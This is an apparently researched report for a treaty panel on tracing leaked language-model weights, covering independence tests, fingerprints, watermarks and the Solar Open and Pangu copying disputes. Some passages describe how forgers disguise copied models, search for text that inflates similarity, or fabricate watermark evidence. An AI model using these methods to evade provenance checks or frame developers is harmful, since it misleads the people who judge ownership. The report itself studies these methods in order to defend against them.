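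Their second test works despite such disguises. The formula for the layer contains two tables of incoming weights, G and U, and each unit has one row in each. Zhu and colleagues run the same text through the two models and record the activations, the numbers that each unit computes from its G row and from its U row. They pair off the units of the two models twice, once using the G numbers and once using the U numbers, and check whether the pairings agree. If a forger has shuffled the units of a copied model, both pairings reveal the same shuffle, whereas for unrelated models they agree only by chance.

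This test gave values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for the three disguised models and for all 69 related pairs. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were again spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Nobody has proved that these values are p-values, although they look like them. The test relies on a conjecture that a forger cannot reorder G without reordering U in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list every change that would preserve a model's answers. A panel that reports the result should describe it as a strong empirical finding, not as a probability.

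They also tried a more thorough disguise. In Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, they replaced one of these layers with a new one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old layer. They did this separately in each of the 32 blocks, and the test linked the new layer to Llama 2 every time. The weakest result, in a block where the new layer imitated the old one poorly, was still around 10⁻²⁶. However, they replaced only one layer at a time, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the test would catch a forger with enough computation to rebuild every layer.

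The second test can compare layers of different sizes, so it also works between models of different designs. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has no separate G and U tables, so Zhu and colleagues trained a substitute layer with both tables to imitate GPT-2's layer. They did the same for a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 and compared the two substitutes, which gave a result of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹.

The test can also show which parts of a model were reused. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one with every block of the other and found that 28 of the original 32 blocks had survived, with numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29 missing. This matters to a panel because a leaked model might contain a few borrowed layers in an otherwise new network, and a single overall score could then overstate or understate the borrowing.

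### Comparing the attention weights

Other methods look at attention, the part of each block that determines how strongly a word draws on the words before it. In October 2025, Zeng, Chen and colleagues published *AWM*, which compares two of the weight tables used in attention, known as the query and key matrices. They argue that a forger who wants to keep a stolen model's abilities can alter these tables only in limited ways, because most changes would disturb the calculations that follow. Apart from real further training, the forger is mainly limited to reordering, flipping signs, rescaling and certain rotations.

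Every model has a table that assigns a long list of numbers to each token, and a disguise may have reordered the numbers in that list or flipped some of their signs. Zeng and colleagues first use the tokens that both models share to match up the positions in their lists, again by solving a linear assignment problem. This reveals the reordering and the flipped signs, which they then undo in the attention tables.

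They then compare the tables using centred kernel alignment, which is insensitive to rotation. For a table X, they calculate XXᵀ, which records how similar each row of X is to every other row. They do the same for the other model's table Y, adjust both results for their averages, and measure how well the two agree. Rotating X by a matrix U changes its entries, but (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the similarities stay the same. The final score is an average over all layers.

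Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated ones, and it separated them perfectly. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 mostly scored above 99 per cent. The related pairs included models whose developers had removed layers, added image or audio input, or used upcycling, which builds a larger model out of the weights of a smaller one. The hardest case was a one-billion-weight model cut down from Llama 3, which still scored about 12 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so a panel could check every large public model in a few days at most.

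The method separated this sample perfectly, but with no false match in 90 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The 90 pairs also come from only 20 models, so the effective sample is smaller than 90. On its own, the method would be a poor basis for sanctions. It is better used alongside the test of Zhu and colleagues, which examines different weights and has a calculated error rate.

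The most useful case for a treaty panel is Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that the Chinese company Alibaba made by training its Qwen2.5-7B on 5.5 trillion more tokens. The method still easily identified Qwen2.5-7B as the source. At a rough estimate of the usual six operations per weight per token, the extra training took over 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the post-training limit in the MIRI draft.

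Evidence from a related method suggests that the distance between the two models is only a crude measure of how much training separates them. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes this method and reports that two versions of Llama 2 with at least 500 billion tokens of further training were each about 12.7 from the original on its scale. A version with 13 billion was at 1.2. But a finance model with 5 million tokens of further training had moved almost twice as far as a mathematics model with 1.8 billion. A large distance therefore suggests substantial further training, but cannot support an estimate in FLOP.

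### Can somebody fake a match?

Instead of hiding a model's descent, a forger might want the leaked file to resemble one of the accused's models. If that model is public, the forger can start from its real weights, and the match will be real but worthless as evidence against the accused. If the model is private and the forger has not stolen it, the forger would have to alter some other model until it appeared to be related to the accused's model.

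Zhang and colleagues' method, SELF, describes a model by 4,096 singular values and eigenvalues calculated from the query and key matrices of its first eight layers. These numbers measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions, and reordering the model or remapping its attention weights does not change them. The method treats two models as related if the total difference between their lists of numbers is below 24. In their tests, quantizing a model to four bits produced a difference of 0.02 or less, so the method would still work on weights leaked in a compressed format.

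Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are unrelated, and the distance between them is 57.4. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B specifically to bring its list closer to Qwen's. After training, its distance to Qwen was still about 52.7, while its distance to the original Llama was only 6.1. The training also ruined the model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) reached 4,071 on a standard set of newspaper articles. The team considered anything above 60 unacceptable.

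The panel can take limited comfort from this, because the experiment covers one pair of models and a short attack, and the people who ran it had designed the method under attack. They also chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on a benchmark of 65 models, and the 99.6 per cent accuracy they report is for that same benchmark. Some models lie close to the threshold. A pruned version of Llama 2 was at 23.3, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5.

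An accuser can produce a false match much more easily by choosing the test. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on HuRef, an older method that compares two models as they process a given text. They searched for a text that would make the unrelated Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B look alike, and after 100 rounds the measured similarity had risen from 28 to 95 per cent without any change to either model. REEF, which also depends on the input text, is prone to false matches even without such manipulation. In trials by Zeng and colleagues, its average score for unrelated pairs was above 40 per cent, and some pairs scored above 95.

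The panel should run its own test rather than rely on a similarity score in the accuser's dossier, however high. The activation test of Zhu and colleagues needs input text, so the panel should draw that text at random after securing the file and not let either side pick it. Raw similarity between weights has its own problems, as the disputes over the Solar and Pangu models show.

### Which model came first

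All the methods described so far can show that two models are related, but not which is the parent. Suppose the accused released a public model last month, and these methods show that the leaked model is related to it. If the leaked model is the child, anyone could have made it since the release. If it is the parent, it existed before the release, when presumably only the accused had it.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell parent from child using a third model of the same family, called a witness. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move a parent's weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to its children are far apart. From a child, the directions to the parent and to a sibling are closer together, because both lead back towards the parent. Similarly, suppose two straight roads leave a town at right angles, each leading to a village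 the same distance away. The villages are 90 degrees apart when seen from the town, but the town and one village are only 45 degrees apart when seen from the other village.

Li and colleagues measure how close two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's movements away from the parent, and λ the length of the first child's movement divided by the second's. The score is ρ at the parent and (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ) at the first child, which is 0.71 for the two villages. The model with the lower score is the parent.

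One method for identifying a model's parent was correct in 95.3 per cent of cases when tested on 176 language models from 16 families. A variant identified the original ancestor in all 16 families. The test used developers' declarations on Hugging Face as the true family trees, and some of those declarations may be wrong.

The rule gives the right answer only if ρ is less than half of λ. This is a problem if the leaked model differs only slightly from its parent and the witness has moved a long way. If the witness has moved ten times as far as the leaked model, λ is 0.1, and any similarity above 0.05 between the two movements reverses the result. The panel should therefore use several witnesses and prefer those that have not moved much further than the leaked model. Li and colleagues also report that the method withstands random noise and the removal of some weights, but a forger who knows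 how the test works is a more serious threat than random noise.

Two matching models may both be children of a third, rather than parent and child. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues' method can to some extent, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent. A match could therefore wrongly implicate an innocent state. If the accused's laboratory built its private model on Llama, and an unrelated forger built the leaked model on Llama too, the two will match. Before the panel draws any conclusion from a match with one of the accused's private models, it has to test both models against every public model that could be their common ancestor.

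### When the other model is out of reach

All of these tests need the weights of both models. The accused may refuse to hand over its private models but agree to let the panel query them. The panel could then use the method from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which can work from the models' answers alone.

The method starts from a list of candidate ancestors. It gives the suspect model and every candidate the same unfinished sentences, then calculates how far each candidate's continuations differ from the suspect's. Next, it tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, given the whole group's scores. If so, it moves that candidate to a set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when the closest remaining candidate fails.

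Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough test sentences, the set has at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing every true ancestor on the list. They tested the method on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights each. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96 per cent of the time and held 2.1 models on average.

That guarantee protects against missing an ancestor. A panel is more concerned about naming an unrelated model, and the method protects less well against that. It assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally distant from the suspect, which is unlikely to hold in practice. One candidate's text may be closer to the suspect's simply because its developer used similar data, and with enough test sentences the method could pick out that model too. Qiu and colleagues see such tools as a first screening before more expensive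 checks, and a panel should likewise use this one to decide which developers to ask for weights.

A developer that won't release its weights might agree to supply only the 4,096 numbers that SELF needs, which would reveal very little about the model. But the panel couldn't know whether the numbers came from the right model unless an inspector watched the calculation.

### What a negative result leaves open

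The panel can only compare the leaked weights with models it has. Many of the most capable models are private, and a state may have built the leaked model on an earlier secret one. A forger with access to a company's unreleased weights could also use them to make a file that matches no public model. The largest models in the trials by Zhu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues had 70 billion weights, about a third of the smallest number that the scenario's file could hold at two bytes per weight. Larger models have more units to compare, so they should if anything be easier to match, but the panel ought to confirm this first on public models of similar size.

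These tests are not designed to detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On the SELF scale it is only 3.4 from the Qwen model, so the test identifies the weights it started from, but it can't identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. If DeepSeek had trained the model from random weights instead, the test would have found no related model. To detect a teacher, the panel has to examine the text the model writes and traces of its training data.

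Developers sometimes average the weights of several models, and the resulting merged models can also be hard to trace. SELF failed to detect a model called TinyLlama in a merged model that contained only a small share of it, as did the other methods that Zhang and colleagues tried.

If the panel has compared the file with every large public model, using a test that works even on disguised copies, and found no match, the file is probably not a public model under a new name. A forger would then have needed to train a model from scratch or obtain a private one, which is much more expensive than disguising a public one. But this result does not make the accused any more likely to be the author than anyone else who could have done either.

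## Two disputes in which similar weights were taken as proof of copying

Public accusations of copying often rest on a single similarity score, without the error rates that the better independence tests provide. In two recent cases, an accuser compared a new model with an older one, got a similarity score close to 1 and announced that the new model was derived from the older one. The accusation against the South Korean company Upstage collapsed within two days, while the earlier one against Huawei remains unsettled. A treaty panel could receive a dossier based on evidence like that in either case.

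### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean government runs a competition to build a national AI model, and the five competing teams must train their models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry looks for random starting weights and a complete training record, and a model that reuses any pre-trained weights does not qualify. Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. The first evaluation was due in mid-January and would eliminate one team.

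On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, wrote that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was the models' LayerNorm weights, a small group that keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found a similarity of 96.8 per cent "in certain sections".

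Upstage replied the next day at a public session in Seoul, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints. The prediction error started high, as it should for a network with random weights, and fell gradually while scores on a standard knowledge test rose. An accused state could use similar records in its defence. Ko apologised on 3 January and said he had gone public before completing further checks because the model was a matter of national discussion.

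Kim also argued that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model. KoreaTechDesk took this to mean that only 0.0004 per cent of Solar Open's weights matched GLM's, but arithmetic supports reading the figure as the LayerNorm weights' share of the model. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and 102.6 billion weights. With the usual two sets of LayerNorm weights per layer, that makes 393,216 LayerNorm weights, or about 0.0004 per cent of the total.

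The small share is a weaker defence than it sounds, because if 393,216 numbers really matched position by position, that would be overwhelming evidence of copying, however large the rest of the model. A comparison of LayerNorm weights also provides no information about the other 99.9996 per cent, so it cannot support Kim's claim, reported by Digital Today, that the rest is completely different from other models. Ko's mistake was in how he measured similarity.

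### Why unrelated models scored so high

At several points in each block, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it and then multiplies each by a LayerNorm weight. Developers usually start all of these weights at 1, and training leaves nearly all of them positive. Two unrelated models therefore usually begin with identical LayerNorm weights and may still have broadly similar ones after training.

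Ko used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights treated as arrows:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Two long lists of random numbers that average zero almost always have a cosine close to 0. Two lists of positive numbers have a higher cosine, because every product in the numerator is positive.

The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's own average before doing the same calculation. It therefore measures whether the two lists rise and fall at the same positions. In the invented example below, model Z is model X after further training, and model Y is unrelated to both.

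| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Weight 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Weight 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity with X | | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with X | | 0.00 | 0.97 |

For X and Y, the products add up to 4.00 and the denominator is 4.16, so the cosine is 0.96. Subtracting the average of 1 from each number leaves +0.2, −0.2, +0.2, −0.2 for X and +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 for Y. Two of the four products are now positive and two are negative, so they add up to 0 and the cosine is 0.

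More generally, if two unrelated lists have the same average m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity will be about m² / (m² + s²). A standard deviation of 18 per cent of the average gives the 96.8 per cent similarity in the press reports. A later analysis put the cosine at 0.99, which would need a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average. The two figures may come from different selections of layers, though this is a guess. Either figure is what one would expect from unrelated models.

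In the later analysis, subtracting the averages reduced the figure for Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air to about 0.01. A pair in which one model derived from the other scored about 1.0, and an unrelated model scored about 0.02. With lists of 4,096 numbers, chance will usually produce a correlation between −0.03 and 0.03, so neither 0.01 nor 0.02 differs meaningfully from zero. Upstage had made the same argument at its session. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that the company repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found that the patterns did not match.

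Before apologising, Ko also argued that the token embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token, had almost the same distribution in both models. But matching distributions don't show that the individual values match, just as two shuffled packs contain the same cards but not necessarily in the same order. Ko attributed the resemblance to a nearly identical structure and training code. Kim replied that Zhipu had never published its training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. The structures are indeed similar. The Solar Open report acknowledges that the team stayed close to the "proven designs" of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, with 128 experts, eight of them active for any token, and one more that every token uses. The competition's rules allowed teams to borrow a design but not weights.

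The correlation of 0.01 removed Ko's evidence, but it did not prove that Upstage had trained from scratch, because a copied model whose internal positions had been consistently reordered would also show a correlation near zero. The evidence for Upstage's account came from the logs and checkpoints.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of making the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The alleged method was upcycling, in which copies of a smaller model's layers typically become the experts of the larger one.

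Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For every layer, they computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). They avoided LayerNorm weights because these are easy to manipulate. The standard deviations form four curves per model, each showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled every curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, stretched the shorter curve if the models had different numbers of layers, and calculated the correlation between corresponding curves.

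The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The analysis also covered models with a documented parent. One of them, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, had curves that still closely resembled those of the 1.8-billion-weight model from which Alibaba had upcycled it.

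This work was much better than the LayerNorm comparison because the method subtracts the averages, and Yoon and colleagues tested it on both unrelated and related models. It still falls well short of proof, for three reasons.

- It discards nearly all the information in the weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the method reduces its attention weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, and two smooth curves can easily correlate by chance, so the effective sample is smaller than 192.
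- Models can score high without sharing weights. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they put down to shared infrastructure and methods. A competitor that closely followed Alibaba's published design and training settings might also score higher than a typical unrelated model.
- They called the probability of a coincidence "extremely low" without calculating it.

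Later tests of the method have given mixed results. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports its performance on LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. The method classified 99.6 per cent of cases correctly. At a threshold that wrongly classed 1 per cent of unrelated pairs as related, it recognised 99.2 per cent of related pairs.

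*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the method on a harder task, using more than 110 pairs of models. Some pairs shared a base model, some were different sizes from the same series, and some came from independent developers. All the pairs with a common base scored high, but the scores of same-series and independent pairs overlapped considerably, including around 0.92. The paper rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, so this figure is not directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927. These findings are compatible with the benchmark results. The method rarely misses a real descendant, but some models that share no weights also score fairly high.

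Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The lab acknowledged using open-source code from other language models, with the required copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The accusers had pointed to one such notice, which named Alibaba's Qwen team. That notice is good evidence that Huawei used Qwen code, but developers can use published code without using the weights that accompany it.

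Both the accusers and a supposed insider were hard to question. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the person who posted the analysis gave no name and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The group later deleted its analysis from the code-sharing site GitHub. Somebody claiming to belong to Huawei's Pangu team then published an account on the same site. According to Feedbagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, this person accused another team at the company of renaming Qwen and DeepSeek models and presenting them as original work. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* also treats the author as an anonymous employee.

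If the author worked on Pangu, the account would be important evidence, possibly more important than the correlation. A panel would first have to confirm the author's job and find out what they had seen themselves. It should also consider that the author could have shaped the account to fit the accusation, which was already public.

It therefore remains uncertain whether Pangu Pro MoE contains weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The high correlation makes this more likely, but how much more depends on how often independently trained models of similar design score as high, which nobody has measured well. Nobody appears to have published a result that both sides accept. Even proof that Pangu was built from Qwen would not show how much of the 13 trillion tokens of training described in Huawei's documentation was done on top of Alibaba's weights.

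### What a panel should require of a similarity score

A panel should start by measuring how high unrelated models score. These models should resemble the disputed pair in design, size and date, because developers copy each other's methods and a comparison with older models could make any recent pair look unusually close. Ko's score would have failed this check, because GLM-4.5-Air would also have looked similar to models that nobody suspected.

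But a baseline of unrelated models supports only a limited claim. Even a hundred separately trained large models make only 50 pairs if each model is used only once, and making no errors on 50 pairs would still be compatible with an error rate of 6 per cent. A high score therefore still needs support from an independence test with a calculated error rate.

The panel also needs a control pair known to be related in the way the accuser alleges. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B was a sensible control for the Pangu claim because Alibaba had made it by upcycling. An ordinary fine-tuned model would have been much less useful, since a light fine-tune hardly changes the weights and almost any method will detect the relationship. If the control scores no higher than the unrelated pairs, a low score for the leaked file is not evidence that the model was trained independently.

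Before it looks at the leaked weights, the panel should publish which weights, formula, threshold and comparison models it will use. A model has dozens of layers and many kinds of weights, and an analyst can compare them in many ways. If a dossier contains only the most striking result, the panel can't tell how many other comparisons its author tried. The panel could also give its analysts the disputed pair unlabeled, mixed in with unlabeled control pairs.

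Finally, the panel should confirm any match with a second method that is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Two methods with different names may measure almost the same thing. Chen and colleagues propose a score called Trace, which starts from the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. Because the weights usually average about zero, this is roughly the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix's size, and such a constant does not affect correlation. Trace and the standard-deviation comparison will therefore give nearly identical scores on the same attention matrices, so agreement between them adds almost no evidence. Trace provides new information only because it also covers other parts of the network.

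Zhang and Goldstein's method would be a better second check on the Pangu claim. It compares the embedding tables and needs only the tokens that the two models share, so a different tokenizer does not rule it out. It finds the rotation that best lines up one table with the other, then the simple reordering of positions that comes closest to that rotation. If the models are unrelated, the rotation is essentially random and no reordering comes very close. The agreement between the two, t, can be at most d, the width of the model, and the estimated p-value is

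p = d! × exp(−t² / 2)

The factor d! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for searching all of them for the best one. For a model as wide as Solar Open, d is 4,096. The formula gives no evidence of a relationship until t reaches about 245, or 6 per cent of its maximum, but at 250 the p-value is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method might miss some combinations of disguises, so a negative result would not completely clear Huawei, but a positive one would be far stronger evidence of copying than a correlation of 0.927. An independent laboratory could do the comparison without Huawei's cooperation, because the weights of both models are public and neither model has to be run.

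## Watermarks, behavioural fingerprints and what the model says about itself

If the leaked model came from a laboratory that never published its weights, the panel may have no second file to compare it with, but it can still study how the model behaves. The laboratory may have given the model a watermark, a deliberate pattern that lets a developer recognise its own work, as Mistral did with the copy that became Miqu. Models also have fingerprints, which are patterns nobody added on purpose. A finished chatbot usually has a name for itself, a recognisable way of writing and some subjects it avoids, and the public is likely to notice these first.

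### How a developer checks for its mark

In a common type of watermark, the developer makes a secret list of unusual inputs and chooses an arbitrary answer to each. These pairs form the key. The developer trains the model on them along with the normal data until the model has memorised them. To test a suspect model, the developer feeds it the inputs, counts the matching answers (hits), and calculates how often an unmarked model would get at least as many.

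Suppose a laboratory's key consists of 40 meaningless phrases, each paired at random with one of ten code words. An unmarked model that has to choose among the ten words will pick the right one a tenth of the time, so it should score about 4. With n inputs and a chance p of a hit on each, the probability of at least k hits is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i inputs out of n. An unmarked model would score 8 or more about 4 per cent of the time, which is far too often for a finding. It would score 22 or more about twice in a trillion tries. The mark can therefore survive a good deal of damage. Even if later training has erased almost half of it, the remaining hits are overwhelming evidence.

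This calculation depends heavily on p, the chance that an unmarked model gives the expected answer. If p were one half, an unmarked model would score 22 or more hits in about 32 per cent of tests. The panel should therefore estimate p by running the same phrases through models that cannot contain the mark.

### Who holds the key

A developer normally uses its watermark key to prove that a model is its own. If the leak is real, the key would help convict the accused state, so the state has no reason to reveal the key or admit that one exists. An innocent state could hand over a key and show that the leaked file scores no better than chance, but the panel could not tell whether the state had ever used that key.

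The accuser may claim to have the key, perhaps from the employee who copied the weights. But anyone with the file can try a few dozen odd phrases, write down the model's answers and present the list as a secret key. Every answer will match, and the formula will give a tiny probability. That probability is meaningless because the formula assumes that somebody chose the answers without looking at the model. A forger who controls the file before its release can also train any mark into the model, including the accused's real one if the forger has stolen the key.

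A dated commitment helps rule out keys invented after a leak. The developer publishes a hash of the key and the model on a known date and reveals the key only in a dispute. If the hash predates the leak, nobody fitted the key to the file after it became public. The panel still needs proof that the accused published the hash, since a forger could have published a hash of its own key before releasing the file.

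### False claims with a genuine date

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that evidence can be unsound even when its date is real. They studied whether a developer could win a dishonest claim of model theft against another who had trained independently. They surveyed eleven watermarking schemes and five fingerprinting schemes, and attacked six of the 16. In most of these, a judge runs the accuser's test inputs through the suspect model and counts the hits.

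Independently trained models often make the same mistakes. If a slight change to a picture makes one image classifier mislabel it, others will often mislabel it too. A dishonest accuser can fill its key with such pictures and commit to them before the rival's model exists. The rival's model will then give the "secret" wrong answers, as would most other models trained for the same task. The commitment's date is genuine, but it shows only that the accuser did not tailor the key to this particular model.

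Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The innocent model had a different design from the accuser's and was trained on different pictures. The judge could set the pass mark using the scores of true copies, which is strict, or using an average of the scores of true copies and independent models, which Liu and colleagues consider more realistic.

| Scheme | How it works | Averaged pass mark (%) | Strict pass mark (%) | Innocent model's score (%) |
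|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Trains the model to mislabel unusual pictures | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | Ties the mark to features that the model needs for normal work | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li | Marks pictures so slightly that they look normal | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | Gives some customers wrong answers, which a copy trained on them will learn | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Lukas | Finds pictures that fool the model and its copies | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

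The false claim passed the averaged threshold every time. The strict threshold would have rejected it under Li and DAWN, but that threshold requires a perfect score, so someone who stole a model could evade it by changing a single answer.

The sixth scheme, dataset inference, tests whether a suspect model learned from the accuser's data. Liu and colleagues tried it on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service without knowing the service's design or training data. The test gave a score of 0.0 with honest evidence and 99.9 with doctored evidence. Once they had trained a few models to practise on, preparing false evidence for any of the schemes took them less than 20 minutes on one chip.

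All of these experiments used image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so the success rates may not carry over to language models. The same error could still appear in a treaty dossier. An accuser might list 200 questions to which the leaked model and the accused's public chatbot give the same strange answers. The panel would need to know how many other chatbots also give those answers before drawing any conclusion.

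Liu and colleagues recommend that the judge train several independent models and reject any key that also identifies those models as stolen. For language models, a panel could instead use public models unconnected to the accused and save most of the cost. In a presentation of the same work, also called *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues warn that an accuser who can submit claims repeatedly may learn to get past the judge's models, and suggest making each attempt expensive. A panel could also keep its list of comparison models secret until the accuser has submitted its evidence.

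It would be safer still for the panel to write the test inputs itself. This works for many fingerprints, because the panel can create the inputs after a dispute has begun. For a watermark, the panel would have to be involved before the developer released the model, and a state running a prohibited project would hardly agree to that.

### A fingerprint with a target chosen in advance

A false claim can also rest on answers that models both get right. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) obtained false matches from three fingerprinting methods by using very easy pictures, which unrelated models all classify correctly and with high confidence. They attribute the false matches to the methods checking only whether two models respond alike. Their alternative requires the developer to choose a specific pattern beforehand and make the model reproduce it.

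In the main experiments, the pattern is a logo of 16 by 16 dots, each black or white. The developer adjusts a set of test pictures until the model's responses, each reduced to a plus or a minus, spell out the 256 dots, then registers the pictures, the logo and the model with a trusted third party. A suspect model counts as derived if it gets no more than 80 dots wrong. An unrelated model whose responses were like coin flips would get about 128 wrong. By the formula used above, with p at one half, its chance of making 80 or fewer errors is below one in a billion.

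FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models in trials. These included fine-tuned and pruned versions, imitations trained on the original's answers and models adapted to a new task. FIT-Print raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, whereas five older methods that also work from a model's answers raised them in 4.0 to 39.6 per cent of cases. Shao and colleagues also tried to make the logo appear in unrelated models, but this hardly changed those models' error rates.

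The one-in-a-billion figure is less reliable than the trial results. When the suspect model revealed only its top answer, unrelated models got an average of 36.9 per cent of the dots wrong under one version of the method. That is about 94 dots, compared with the 128 expected from coin flips. If each dot were independently wrong at that rate, an unrelated model would make 80 or fewer errors about once in 30 tries. Shao and colleagues saw no false alarm in this test either, but a panel should not quote the one-in-a-billion figure as the real error rate.

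Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the method resists false claims, and they also acknowledge that the trusted registry it needs does not exist. Their trials on text used only GPT-2 and BERT, two small models from 2019 or earlier. A state that hides a training run is unlikely to register the resulting model. The method would be more useful to an honest state that registered a lawful model and later found it presented as evidence of a violation (explanation D).

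### Recognising a model by its answers

Behavioural fingerprints require no preparation by the developer. A recent example is *Stemma*, which Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) designed for language models. It relies on multiple-choice questions because two models can word the same answer differently, whereas these questions limit both to the same four options.

Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, and selects 40 on which the source model

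- picks the same option no matter how the four are ordered;
- prefers it to the others by a wide margin;
- is wrong, according to the answer sheet;
- disagrees with an unrelated model used for comparison.

Correct answers are of little use because most capable models give them. The suspect model answers each of 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the source model's choices.

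In one example, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the source model, Qwen-2.5-7B, made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unrelated although Alibaba also made it, matched on only 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 randomly picked questions, the scores were much closer, at 32 and 21.

The full trial covered 770 pairs made from 56 public models. At a setting that wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma correctly linked 87.8 per cent of related pairs. In a separate trial that varied a model's hidden instructions and other settings, it correctly linked 93.5 per cent. These are good results for a method that uses only the suspect model's answers, though the tests on weights are far more reliable.

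Stemma needs the source model's internal scores but only text from the suspect model. In an ordinary copyright dispute, the source is the accuser's own model. A treaty panel has the leaked weights but can usually reach the accused's models only through a public chatbot, so it should build the fingerprint from the leaked file and put the questions to the chatbot. The accused would not have to hand over anything. A match would give the panel good reason to ask for the chatbot's weights, but it could also occur because the two models share a public ancestor.

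Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. They note that somebody who knew which questions to expect could change the model's answers, and they warn against using Stemma as the only basis for attribution or enforcement. They did not test whether a forger could produce a false match. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a small model tuned to pass as a larger one from the same family. One identification test identified it as the larger model 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the larger model itself. When the two models came from different families, the success rate was only 0 to 6 per cent.

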